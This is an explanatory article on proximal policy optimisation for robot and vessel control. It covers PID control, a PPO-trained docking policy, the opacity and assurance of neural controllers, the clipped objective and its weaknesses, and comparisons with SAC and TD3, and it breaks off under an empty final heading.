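# Proximal policy optimisation for robot control, and the assurance of its controllers on vessels and vehicles

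## Controllers learned from reward

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published it in 2017. Engineers use it to train the neural networks that steer legged robots, drones and vehicles, and researchers have tried it on ships. The training produces a controller, a component that takes in measurements and sends out commands many times a second. Unlike reading a conventional controller, reading a trained network reveals almost nothing about what it will do, which matters where a wrong command can hurt somebody.

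### The control loop

Åström and Murray (2006), in the draft of their textbook on feedback, describe the basic control loop as sensing, computation and actuation. Sensors measure what the machine is doing. The controller compares this with what the machine should be doing and computes a correction. Actuators (motors, valves, rudders, thrusters) apply the correction, and the sensors measure the machine's response. Each correction affects the next measurement, so a badly chosen one can be worse than none. If it overshoots and the next one overshoots further, the machine oscillates or goes out of control. A thermostat has a mild form of this problem because heat keeps arriving after the heater goes off, so a good thermostat switches the heater off slightly before the room reaches the target temperature.

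Most designed controllers are of one type, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. In a car's cruise control, with e standing for the set speed minus the actual speed, it computes the extra engine force u as

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

The first term reacts to the present error, the second to error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd, and can work out on paper what follows from the choice. Take a 1,500 kg car whose drag grows by 50 newtons for every extra metre per second, and use the first term alone, with Kp at 1,450 newtons per metre per second. A 5% slope pulls the car back with about 736 newtons. Newton's second law then gives

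1,500 · de/dt = 736 − (1,450 + 50) · e

The error settles at 736/1,500, or about half a metre per second. From any starting speed, the gap between the error and that value shrinks by about 63% every second. The loop is therefore stable, but it leaves the car a little slow on hills, which the integral term corrects. This analysis depends on a model that ignores engine delay, and with enough delay a high gain brings the oscillation back. But a reviewer can examine the model and challenge it.

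Conventional ship controllers are more elaborate, but an engineer can still check each stage separately. The master's thesis *Dynamic Positioning using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that, to hold a ship in place, a motion controller first calculates the total force and turning moment needed, and a separate thrust allocation scheme then divides these among the thrusters. A 2021 journal article of the same name describes a single neural network that did both jobs after training on a digital twin, a simulation built to match a particular vessel. The network turns measurements directly into thruster commands, so there is no intermediate desired force for an engineer to check.

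### Learning by trial and score

In reinforcement learning, the controller learns the rule that turns measurements into commands, rather than having an engineer write it. At each time step the learned controller, called the *policy*, receives an *observation*, a list of numbers describing the situation, and returns an *action*, the list of numbers that goes to the actuators. The machine or its simulation then moves on one step, and a formula written by the engineer returns a *reward*, a single number that scores the result. An *episode* is one run from a starting position to an end such as success, a collision or a limit on the number of steps. Meyer, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance*, used PPO to train a simulated vessel to follow a path around fixed obstacles, and they stress that this kind of feedback is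 evaluative, meaning that the reward grades what happened but never supplies the action that would have been right.

Grading one step at a time would be short-sighted. A ship that earns reward for closing on the quay does well at full speed until it can no longer stop. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

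where γ, the discount factor, is normally a little below 1. With γ at 0.9, an action that earns nothing for two steps and 10 on the third has a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

Whether 8.1 is good depends on the situation, so a second network, the *critic*, estimates the return to expect from a given state if the policy carries on as it is. The *advantage* is the action's result minus the critic's estimate. If the estimate were 6, the advantage would be +2.1 and training would make the action more likely in that situation. If it were 9, the advantage would be −0.9 and the action would become less likely, even though it earned a positive reward. Meyer and colleagues write the exact quantity as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V is the expected return from state s and Q is the expected return from s when the first action is a. They explain that subtracting V greatly reduces the noise in the direction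 of learning while leaving its average unchanged. The critic is used only during training.

In *continuous control*, actions are quantities on a scale, such as forces and angles, and PPO handles these directly. A deep Q-network instead estimates the return of each action in a predefined set. The thesis *High-level Action Planning for Marine Vessels using Reinforcement Learning* uses one to guide a vessel from outside a port to its docking space. This approach suits decisions such as which way to go but not thruster control, because dividing five commands into only 11 levels each gives 11⁵ = 161,051 combinations to compare at every step.

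### A vessel that docks itself

Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, studied a policy that docks a simulated vessel in a model of Trondheim harbour. Ella-Lovise Rørvik trained the policy with PPO for her 2020 master's thesis. Docking consists of the approach from open water, berthing (manoeuvring in confined water until the vessel lies still beside the quay), and mooring, when the crew ties the vessel up. The policy covers the approach and the berthing. An episode starts up to 400 m from the berth and lasts at most 2,500 steps. It ends early if the vessel touches the harbour, which the simulation always treats as failure, though real harbours usually tolerate a gentle bump.

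The case for learning here is that docking is hard to model, because wind and current disturb a ship more when it moves slowly, as it does near the quay. Rørvik's policy needed no equations of motion, but the simulator it trained in did, and it modelled the ship as a rigid body moving in the plane with constant damping. The difficulty of modelling therefore now lies in the simulator. Docking can also be controlled without learning. NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists a 2024 paper on nonlinear PID control for docking a large container ship in wind and currents. One of its three authors, Anastasios Lekkas, also co-wrote the work on the PPO vessel.

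The vessel has two azimuth thrusters at the stern, which swivel to direct their thrust, and a tunnel thruster near the bow, which pushes only sideways. The policy takes nine numbers as input and outputs five.

| | Quantity | Numbers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Position relative to the berth, along and across the vessel | 2 | none stated; starts up to 400 m away |
| Input | Difference between actual and desired heading | 1 | none stated |
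| Input | Forward speed, sideways speed, rate of turn | 3 | none stated |
| Input | Whether the vessel has touched an obstacle | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Input | Distance and direction of the nearest obstacle | 2 | none stated |
| Command | Force of each azimuth thruster | 2 | −70 to 100 kN |
| Command | Angle of each azimuth thruster | 2 | −90 to 90 degrees |
| Command | Force of the tunnel thruster | 1 | −50 to 50 kN |

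The contact input matters only in training, where it triggers a large penalty and ends the episode, so in normal running the policy works from the other eight inputs. Gjærum and colleagues say that a network should be able to manage with only the vessel's pose and velocities, and that they added the more direct measurements to make training faster and more stable. A more serious problem is that the inputs include no measurement of wind or current and nothing about the second-nearest obstacle, so two situations that differ only in these respects produce exactly the same command.

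The five commands act on a vessel that can move in three ways (forwards, sideways and in rotation), so many thruster settings give the same overall push. When a thruster's force is zero, its angle makes no difference. Gjærum and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage for learning, because the policy can find manoeuvres nobody planned, but they concede that it also makes each command's purpose harder to see.

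### Opacity

Between the nine inputs and the five commands lie two hidden layers of 400 units each. A unit multiplies every number reaching it by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and passes the sum on if it is positive or passes on zero if it is not. An output stage squeezes the final five sums into the range from −1 to 1, which then stands for the range of each thruster command. Counting the weights and offsets gives:

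- from the inputs to the first layer, 9 × 400 + 400 = 4,000;
- from the first layer to the second, 400 × 400 + 400 = 160,400;
- from the second layer to the commands, 400 × 5 + 5 = 2,005.

The docking policy has 166,405 parameters in total. (The critic, with the same hidden layers and a single output, had another 164,801.) No single parameter stands for a rule such as "slow down near the quay", and if the network has come to follow such a rule, no label shows which weights produce it. An engineer can say in advance what doubling Kp in the cruise control will do. Changing one first-layer weight in the docking policy, however, can shift all five commands whenever the unit it feeds is active, by amounts that depend on the other 166,404 parameters.

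A policy is *opaque* when the reasons for its commands, and the limits within which those commands are sensible, cannot be found by reading its parameters. Rørvik's team could print every parameter, and someone could reproduce any command exactly by hand, but this would not show how the policy behaves in situations nobody has calculated. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), writing about the same vessel in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, argue that opacity strongly limits the real-world use of such networks for economic, safety and assurance reasons.

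Controllers trained with PPO are hard to read when they are neural networks, and the same network trained by any other algorithm would be just as hard to read. PPO and related methods adjust the parameters of a function by small steps in the direction that raises the return. According to Meyer and colleagues, the function need only be differentiable, meaning that a small change in a parameter has a well-defined effect on the output. Neural networks and linear formulas both meet this requirement. For the docking vessel, a linear policy with one weight for each pairing of input and command, plus a constant for each command, would have 9 × 5 + 5 = 50 parameters, few enough to print on a page and analyse with textbook methods. PPO could train this policy, or tune the gains of a PID controller. The linear policy might dock badly, since berthing from any angle probably calls for different responses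 in different parts of the harbour, and that is why people accept the network.

### What is left to check

*Assurance* is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a conventional controller, much of that confidence comes from examining the controller itself. Reviewers check the logic for mistakes, and they trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code to the requirement it serves.

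Rørvik trained the docking policy without regard to any speed regulations in the harbour, so a speed limit would have to be added later. In a designed controller, an engineer would cap the commanded speed, and a reviewer could find the cap, read its value and check that nothing later in the program overrides it. The network has no place for such a cap. The engineer can change the reward to penalise speeding and train again, but this alters all 166,405 parameters at once and makes speeding less frequent by an amount that has to be measured. Confidence in the old version's behaviour near the quay does not carry over to the new one.

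Without review and tracing, there are four other sources of evidence. Testing runs the policy from many starting points and counts the failures. It works on any controller, including opaque ones, but provides little evidence about cases the tests missed. Explanation is an attempt to recover the reasons for the policy's actions afterwards, for instance by fitting a simpler, readable model to the network's behaviour. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021) compares three explanation methods on a PPO-trained docking policy, on the premise that problems of interpretability and trust must be solved before networks can be used safely in real operations. However, a readable model that fits the network nearly everywhere may still differ from it where accuracy matters most.

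A mathematical proof shows that the command stays within stated limits for every observation within stated bounds. This is stronger evidence than any number of tests, but somebody must first choose the bounds, and the table above has hardly any for the inputs. The last resort is a run-time guard, a simpler and separately checked component that overrides the policy when a command would be unsafe. The guard leaves the network as opaque as before, but moves the burden of assurance onto logic small enough to review. It works only if it can detect danger from the vessel's measurements in time to stop the ship.

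## How PPO updates the policy

Training with PPO repeats a short cycle hundreds or thousands of times. The current policy drives the simulated machine for a while, and the software uses recordings of the run to change the policy's parameters in many small steps. It then deletes the recordings and starts again with the changed policy. Gjærum and colleagues report that the docking vessel's policy needed about 6 million simulator steps to converge.

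Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out the cycle roughly as follows.

1. Run the current policy in N parallel copies of the simulator for T steps each. At every step, record the observation, the action, the reward, the critic's estimate and how likely the policy was to take that action.
2. Compute an advantage for every recorded action and a target value for the critic.
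3. Shuffle the N × T records and split them into minibatches, small groups of perhaps 64.
4. For each minibatch, compute how likely the policy now is to take each recorded action. Put this into the objective and move the parameters a small step in the direction that raises it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for several passes over the same records.
6. Delete the records and return to step 1 with the updated policy.

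For its tests on simulated robots, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* set T to 2,048, used minibatches of 64 and made ten passes over each batch of recordings. With one copy of the simulator, that is 32 small steps per pass and 320 per batch. Earlier policy gradient methods took one step per sample and then needed fresh data. PPO is still an *on-policy* method because it learns only from data the current policy gathered, while off-policy methods also learn from a store of older data. Strictly, the data are slightly out of date after the first of the 320 steps, and most of PPO's design deals with that.

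### Exploring with a Gaussian policy

PPO trains a policy with deliberate randomness, because a policy that always gave the same command in the same situation would never produce evidence that another command works better. For continuous commands, the standard choice is a *Gaussian policy*, in which the network computes a mean for each command and the software draws the actual command from a bell curve around it. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), the network computes only the mean. The curve's standard deviation, which sets its width, is a separate trainable number for each command and is the same in every situation. The 2017 experiments used the same design.

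In an example with invented numbers, the action for one of the docking vessel's azimuth thrusters has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in some situation, on the network's scale from −1 to 1. If that scale maps evenly onto the thruster's range of −70 to 100 kN, the mean is 32 kN and one standard deviation is 42.5 kN. A draw of 0.60 commands 66 kN of thrust. About one draw in sixteen falls outside the scale, and the software has to cut it back to the thruster's limit.

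If the 66 kN gave a better result than the critic predicted, the update moves the mean towards it. Training can also narrow the curve once variation stops improving results. For a simulated humanoid, Schulman and colleagues instead lowered the standard deviation on a fixed schedule, from about 0.5 to about 0.2.

The noise is no longer needed on the finished machine, so engineers normally send only the mean action. For a Gaussian, the mean is also the most likely action. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026), a study of robot policies trained by methods other than PPO, suggests this as an explanation for why executing the mean alone worked well there. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mentions mean-action evaluation for continuous control, but warns against removing the noise where the policy depends on it. For example, a Gaussian has only one peak, so if passing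 an obstacle on either side is equally good, a wide Gaussian centred on the obstacle may do tolerably in training while its mean steers straight at the obstacle. The rewards logged during training come from the noisy policy, so engineers have to test the noiseless one separately.

### Estimating the advantage

The exact advantage depends on the true expected return, which nobody knows. The software has only the recorded rewards and the critic's estimates. The simplest estimate looks one step ahead:

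δ = r + γ V(next state) − V(current state)

This is the reward received, plus the critic's discounted estimate of what follows, minus what the critic estimated beforehand. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed adding up these one-step surprises with shrinking weights:

Â₀ = δ₀ + (γλ) δ₁ + (γλ)² δ₂ + …

Here Â is the estimated advantage and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the engineer chooses. Suppose γ is 0.99, λ is 0.96, and the three recorded rewards are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0. Suppose also that the critic's values are 5.0, 5.2 and 5.0 for the states before each reward, and 5.5 for the state after the last reward.

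| Step | Reward | Value before | Value after | δ | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 1.148 | 1 | 1.148 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.250 | 0.9504 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 2.445 | 0.9033 | 2.208 |

The first action's advantage is the sum of the last column, about 3.59. Well over half of it comes from something that happened two steps later, and the formula includes no test of whether the first action caused it.

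With λ at 0 the estimate would be 1.15, which relies entirely on the critic after the first reward, so an inaccurate critic biases the result. With λ at 1 it would be 3.79, which uses every recorded reward at full discounted weight, so a lucky current two steps later is credited to the action. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse fault, because more data averages out the luck but does not remove the bias. They also found that the best λ is well below the best γ.

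The final critic value, 5.5, stands for everything after the recording stopped. If the vessel had instead struck the quay at that moment, nothing would follow, the value would be 0, and the first action's advantage would drop to −1.32 before any collision penalty. (Anyone programming this from the 2017 paper should know that it misprints the last exponent in the sum as T − t + 1. It should be T − t − 1.)

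### The policy gradient and its step size

The plain *policy gradient* is the average, over all recorded steps, of

Â · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is how likely the policy is to take the recorded action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of that likelihood fastest. A negative advantage reverses that direction. In the thruster example, moving the mean raises the log-likelihood of the recorded 0.60 at a rate of (0.60 − 0.20)/0.5² = 1.6. Multiplied by the advantage of 3.59, this makes an upward push of about 5.75 on the mean, which the training software converts into changes to all the weights that affect it.

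The gradient gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters, but not how far they can safely move. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of PPO said that small steps make progress hopelessly slow, while large ones can cause a catastrophic drop in performance. An image classifier usually recovers from a bad step because its training photographs stay the same, and the next batch corrects the error. A controller gathers its own data, so a bad step also affects the next batch. If one oversized step leaves the docking policy thrusting hard towards the quay, the next batch will consist mostly of early collisions, with few of the gentle approaches that training needs to reinforce. The critic's estimates will also still be for the previous policy. Later batches may repair the damage, but the policy may also settle into a poor habit, such as staying away from the harbour.

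Taking many small steps on the same batch does not solve this, because the steps add up. When the advantage is negative, Â · log π grows without limit as the mean moves away from the recorded action, so repeated passes keep pushing the mean further away. Schulman and colleagues report that reusing data with the plain policy gradient often led to "destructively large policy updates".

### The trust region

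Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the 2015 method by an overlapping group of researchers, limits how far the policy may move in one update. It starts from the *probability ratio*

r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

which is above 1 if the new policy is more likely than the old one to take the recorded action. TRPO maximises the average of r · Â. The ratio corrects for the fact that the old policy chose the actions: an action the new policy would take 1.27 times as often counts 1.27 times. But nothing corrects for the states. A changed policy would take the vessel to other parts of the harbour, and the recordings hold only the places the old policy visited. This average is therefore a stand-in for the true return, and *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) stresses that its gradient predicts the true one only near the current policy.

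Schulman and colleagues proved how wrong the stand-in can be:

true return ≥ stand-in − C · (largest KL divergence over all states)

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how different two probability distributions are. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of the old likelihood to the new one, averaged over the old policy's actions, and it is zero when the two policies match. C is four times the largest possible advantage, times γ/(1 − γ)². An update that maximises the right-hand side can never lower the true return, provided the advantages are exact. But with γ at 0.99, C is 39,600 times the largest advantage, which makes the steps far too small to be useful.

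TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit. It maximises the stand-in while keeping the average KL divergence at or below δ, a number the engineer sets (not the δ of the advantage formula). The 2015 robot experiments all used δ = 0.01. For two bell curves of equal width, the divergence is the squared difference of the means divided by twice the squared standard deviation. Moving the thruster's mean from 0.20 to 0.40 would give a divergence of 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, eight times that limit. A divergence of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of about 0.07, or 6 kN, but TRPO limits only the average over states, so the shift can be larger in some of them.

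To enforce the limit, TRPO has to account for how sharply the KL divergence rises in every direction of parameter space. For the docking policy's 166,405 parameters, a full table of these curvatures would have 27.7 billion entries and take up about 111 gigabytes at single precision. TRPO avoids writing the table out by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds the step by multiplying the table by a series of vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as one gradient. Schulman and colleagues used ten per update, which would take up over 90% of a naive program's computation. They reduced this to roughly the computation of one extra gradient by using only a tenth of the data for the multiplications. The program then tests the step and shrinks it until the stand-in improves and the limit holds. They found that without this check, the method occasionally took steps that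 wrecked the policy.

TRPO's drawbacks include its computing time and its complexity. According to the 2017 paper, it is also incompatible with networks that contain random noise or in which the policy and the critic share parameters.

### The clipped objective

PPO replaces the limit with a change to the objective, so that ordinary gradient steps will do. Its *clipped objective* is the average over the recorded steps of

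min( r · Â , clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

The clip function leaves r unchanged if it is inside the range and otherwise replaces it with the nearer endpoint. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose some gradient steps have moved the thruster's mean from 0.20 to 0.40, with the standard deviation still at 0.5. The recorded action was 0.60. For two bell curves of equal width,

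log r = ((0.60 − 0.20)² − (0.60 − 0.40)²) / (2 × 0.5²) = (0.16 − 0.04)/0.5 = 0.24

so r is e^0.24, about 1.27. The unclipped term is 1.27 × 3.59 = 4.57 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 3.59 = 4.31. The minimum picks 4.31, which stays the same if the mean moves a little further, so this record contributes no gradient. The incentive to make the action more likely disappeared when the mean passed about 0.34.

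If the same action had an advantage of −3.59, the terms would be −4.57 and −4.31, and the minimum would be the unclipped term, −4.57. This term still depends on r, so its gradient is nonzero and pushes the ratio back down.

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | gradient raises the ratio | gradient raises the ratio | no gradient |
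| Negative advantage | no gradient | gradient lowers the ratio | gradient lowers the ratio |

By design, the objective stops rewarding a change that has gone far enough in the right direction but always corrects a change in the wrong direction. Changes in the wrong direction are common because all the records share one network, so a step that helps in fifty situations can make a bad action more likely in another. Clipping without the minimum would leave these errors uncorrected once they passed the edge of the range. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested that version and found that it performed very badly.

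At the start of every iteration the new and old policies are the same, so every ratio is 1 and the first step follows the plain policy gradient. Clipping matters only from the second step on, and it takes effect sooner when there are more commands or less noise. With independent noise on each command, the ratios multiply, so if all five of the docking vessel's commands shifted like this one, the ratio for the whole action would be e^1.2, or 3.3. Reducing the noise has an even stronger effect. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same shift in the mean would give a ratio of e^6, about 400, for a single command. As the noise shrinks during training, smaller and smaller adjustments reach the edge of the clipping range.

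### The penalty variant, the critic and the entropy bonus

The 2017 paper also describes a version without clipping, which subtracts a penalty from the stand-in:

average of r · Â − β · KL

No single β suits a whole training run, so the program adjusts it after each update. It measures the KL divergence, then halves β if the divergence is below a set target divided by 1.5 and doubles β if it is above 1.5 times the target. The penalty approximates the one in TRPO's theory, but its coefficient is small enough to allow useful steps.

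In both versions the critic has to keep up with the changing policy. It trains on a squared error, (V(s) − target)², where the usual target is the old critic value plus the estimated advantage. In the worked example the target for the first state is 5.0 + 3.59 = 8.59, and the squared error starts at about 12.9. If the policy and critic are parts of one network, the program combines everything into a single objective:

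clipped objective − c₁ · critic error + c₂ · entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are, and rewarding it discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. For a Gaussian policy, entropy depends only on the standard deviations, so the bonus works against shrinking them. The 2017 robot experiments used separate policy and value networks and no entropy bonus. The Atari experiments in the same paper set c₁ to 1 and c₂ to 0.01.

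### The 2017 experiments

Schulman and colleagues compared these objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pendulum to walking on two legs. They ran each setting for a million simulator steps per task, with three random seeds. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1.

| Objective | Best setting | Score at best setting | Scores across settings tried |
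|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 3 | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Neither | none | −0.39 | −0.39 |

The average for "neither" is negative because on one task, a running two-legged model called half cheetah, training left the policy far worse than random. The results are strong evidence that the update needs some restraint, but much weaker evidence that clipping is the best one. Clipping beats the adaptive penalty by 0.08, while the choice of ε alone moves the score by 0.12, and the paper gives no margin of error for its 21 runs per setting.

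In the same paper, PPO beat tuned versions of TRPO and several other methods on almost all of the seven tasks. It also trained a simulated humanoid to run towards a moving target and to get up while cubes hit it. Across 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average reward over all of training in 30. ACER, which learns from stored as well as new data, had the best final score in 28, against PPO's 19. All of these results come from simulation, so they do not show how PPO performs on a physical machine.

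Later work questioned how much of this came from clipping. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, attributed most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to details of the code. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, in the same study, PPO without clipping did as well as the full algorithm. That is hard to reconcile with the score of −0.39, unless the added details, such as a learning rate that falls over time, also keep the policy from moving too far. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, hold that clipping matters for stability even though it restrains the policy only loosely.

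### What clipping does not guarantee

PPO's clipped objective aims to keep the policy from overreacting to one batch of data, but it does not impose a trust region, although Gjærum and colleagues describe PPO as using one. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* that the policy can step arbitrarily far beyond the clipping range and never return.

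The ratio can pass the limit because, where the table above reads "no gradient", the record stops pushing it outwards but does not pull it back. Other records still move the shared weights, and if their gradients point the same way, they carry the ratio further out. Wang and colleagues proved that a small enough step will do this whenever the batch's overall gradient lines up with the record's. In a count over a million samples, they found that condition in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. With an upper limit of 1.2, they measured ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites ratios as high as 40.

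A ratio that stays in range can still hide a large policy change, because it concerns only the recorded action. Suppose the thruster policy changed from a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.5 to a mean of 0.7145 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The recorded action, 0.60, would be almost exactly as likely as before, so its ratio would be 1 and clipping would do nothing. Yet the KL divergence would be about 100, ten thousand times the limit in the TRPO experiments. Wang and colleagues proved the general result that a bounded ratio places no upper limit on the divergence. Xie and colleagues object that this considers only a single record, and that ratios near 1 over a large enough batch do limit the average change. They are right about the average, but a batch of 2,048 steps may hold only a few records from a rarely visited part of the harbour, and the policy can change a good deal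 there while the ratios stay near 1.

The theory does not settle the matter. Tan and colleagues note that the mirror learning framework covers the clipped objective and guarantees steady improvement. But this result applies to an idealised update with exact advantages, whereas PPO makes a fixed number of passes with estimated ones. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) covers learned critics and repeated passes, but its proof assumes that the KL divergence is limited at every inner step, which clipping does not ensure. The paper adds that clipping can bias the direction of the update because it removes only some records from the average. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) still lists instability from large ratios among the open problems.

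Researchers have proposed repairs. Wang and colleagues reverse the slope outside the range, so that a record there pulls the policy back, and they trigger this by the KL divergence instead of the ratio. Xie and colleagues replace clipping with a smooth penalty:

r · Â − |Â| · (r − 1)² / (2ε)

In the thruster example, with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.27, this gives a slope of about −1.28 where PPO has zero, which pulls the ratio back to 1.2. Both groups report better scores than PPO on their own benchmarks. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, found three other ways in which standard PPO fails outside the usual benchmarks, and prevented them by changing the objective or the form of the policy's probability distribution.

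Most people who use standard PPO add a safeguard outside the objective. The program measures the approximate KL divergence during the passes and can then end them early or lower the learning rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends this measurement because it reveals destructive changes even with clipping on. These measures make a collapse less likely, but an update can still make the policy worse, and the last policy of a run may not be its best. An engineer should therefore save versions throughout training and compare them in separate tests with the noise switched off.

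## Why PPO is the usual choice, and when another method is better

Most groups that train robots in simulation start with PPO. *QTOP* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots that copy human movement, attributes this to the algorithm's stability, its ability to use many simulators at once and its highly optimised code. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) calls PPO the de facto standard for legged robots. Since late 2025, however, several groups have reported faster training with other methods, and some of the reasons given for PPO also apply to those methods.

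### The usual reasons

PPO and its two main off-policy rivals, soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), all produce real-valued commands directly, which a deep Q-network cannot do. SAC scales its commands to a range that the engineer sets beforehand, and if that range is much wider than the robot needs, the first random movements are violent. Sabatini and colleagues count this among the causes of SAC's poor results in parallel simulation. PPO's usual Gaussian policy doesn't need a preset range. This small difference would matter little for the docking vessel, because its thrusters have known limits.

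PPO displaced TRPO because it needs only first-order gradients, but that gives it no advantage over SAC and TD3, which also use only first-order gradients. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes PPO as having fewer design choices than SAC, which needs a setting for how random the policy should be.

The evidence that PPO tolerates rough tuning is mixed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, describe PPO as stable and easy to tune, which carries some weight because they are promoting a rival method. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) reports the opposite for a simulated two-armed space robot. SAC reached 80% success with all five random seeds, and PPO never did within 4 million steps. PPO settled into collecting reward without finishing the task, even when the researchers changed the discount factor, the training budget and the reward. They warn against reading this as a general ranking.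 Still, a docking reward given steadily for being near the berth could similarly teach a vessel to hover just off the quay.

The strongest reason for using PPO is that it suits parallel simulation. PPO needs a fresh batch of data after every update, and a graphics processor can supply one quickly by simulating thousands of robots at once. Sabatini and colleagues ran 8,192 robots for 24 steps each, which gives 196,608 records per iteration. *CTBC* (2025), a paper on wheeled two-legged robots, reports that one team used PPO to train a walking policy in 20 minutes, and that the policy worked on a real robot without further training.

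Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, tested this advantage on 18 simulated tasks with six seeds each. They compared PPO with SAC and with TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the machine and plans with it. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer simulator steps, but parallel PPO often produced a good policy in less time. The comparison favours PPO in one respect, because SAC and TD-MPC2 ran in their usual forms, which are not massively parallel. The graphs of training time also emphasise the best of the six runs, so they give little indication of how often a run goes wrong. The researchers also varied the simulator's physical parameters at five levels of breadth. This domain randomisation helped all three algorithms, and none was consistently ahead. Tolerance of an inaccurate simulator is therefore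 not a good reason to prefer PPO.

A weaker reason for choosing PPO is convenience. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that PPO is often the only algorithm that common robot-learning toolkits support. Using a supported algorithm saves an engineer weeks of work, but toolkit support doesn't show that PPO learns better. Comparisons within these toolkits are also biased towards PPO, because people designed many of the reward functions and action ranges while training with it.

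### The cost of fresh data

PPO discards its data after each update, which matters little in a fast simulator but is a serious drawback where data is slow to collect. At one command per second, a real vessel would need 69 days of continuous manoeuvring to gather the docking policy's 6 million training steps, with frequent collisions early on. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends PPO where new runs are quick and easy to collect, and SAC or TD3 where robot time is scarce, but adds that neither approach is always better.

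Off-policy methods can learn on the machine itself. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes SERL, a system that learned assembly, cable routing and object relocation on real robots in 25 to 50 minutes, with near-perfect success. SERL depends on automatic rewards and a way to reset the scene after each attempt, and resetting is much harder when a ship has hit a quay. Learning on the machine would also require new tests after every change to the policy.

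### How SAC and TD3 reuse data

SAC and TD3 store each step's state, action, reward and next state in a *replay buffer*, which often holds a million steps or more. PPO cannot simply do the same, because its advantages compare each action with what the old policy would have achieved, and because the probability ratios that correct for a changed policy become erratic as the change grows. A modest shift in all five of the docking vessel's commands already gave a ratio of 3.3. After hundreds of updates, a few steps with enormous ratios would outweigh the rest.

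The off-policy methods avoid ratios by training a critic that estimates Q(s, a) for the current policy, instead of V(s). In its basic form the critic's training target is

target = r + γ Q(next state, a′)

where a′ is the action that the *current* policy would take in the next state, whatever the old policy did there. Suppose a stored record has a reward of 0.5, γ is 0.99 and the critic values the policy's present choice at 5.0. The target is 0.5 + 4.95 = 5.45. Thousands of updates later, the policy may have found a better action for that next state, worth 6.0, and the same record then gives a target of 6.44. The record stays useful because the physics it describes has not changed.

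The policy learns by moving its commands in the direction that increases Q. This is efficient, but if the critic overrates an untried action, the policy moves towards it, and later targets inherit the error. *FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the danger grows with the number of commands, because the stored data then cover less of the possible range. PPO's critic is less exposed because it estimates values only for states, and the policy never searches it for high-scoring actions.

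Both methods defend themselves by training two critics and using the lower estimate. TD3 also updates the policy less often than the critics and blurs a′ with a little noise, so that a narrow false peak in Q has less effect. Its policy gives one fixed command per situation and explores through added noise. SAC keeps a random policy and adds its entropy to the return:

target = r + γ ( min(Q₁, Q₂) − α log π(a′ | next state) )

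The temperature α sets how strongly the objective rewards randomness, and the software usually adjusts α during training to keep the policy's entropy near a chosen level.

### The recent challenge

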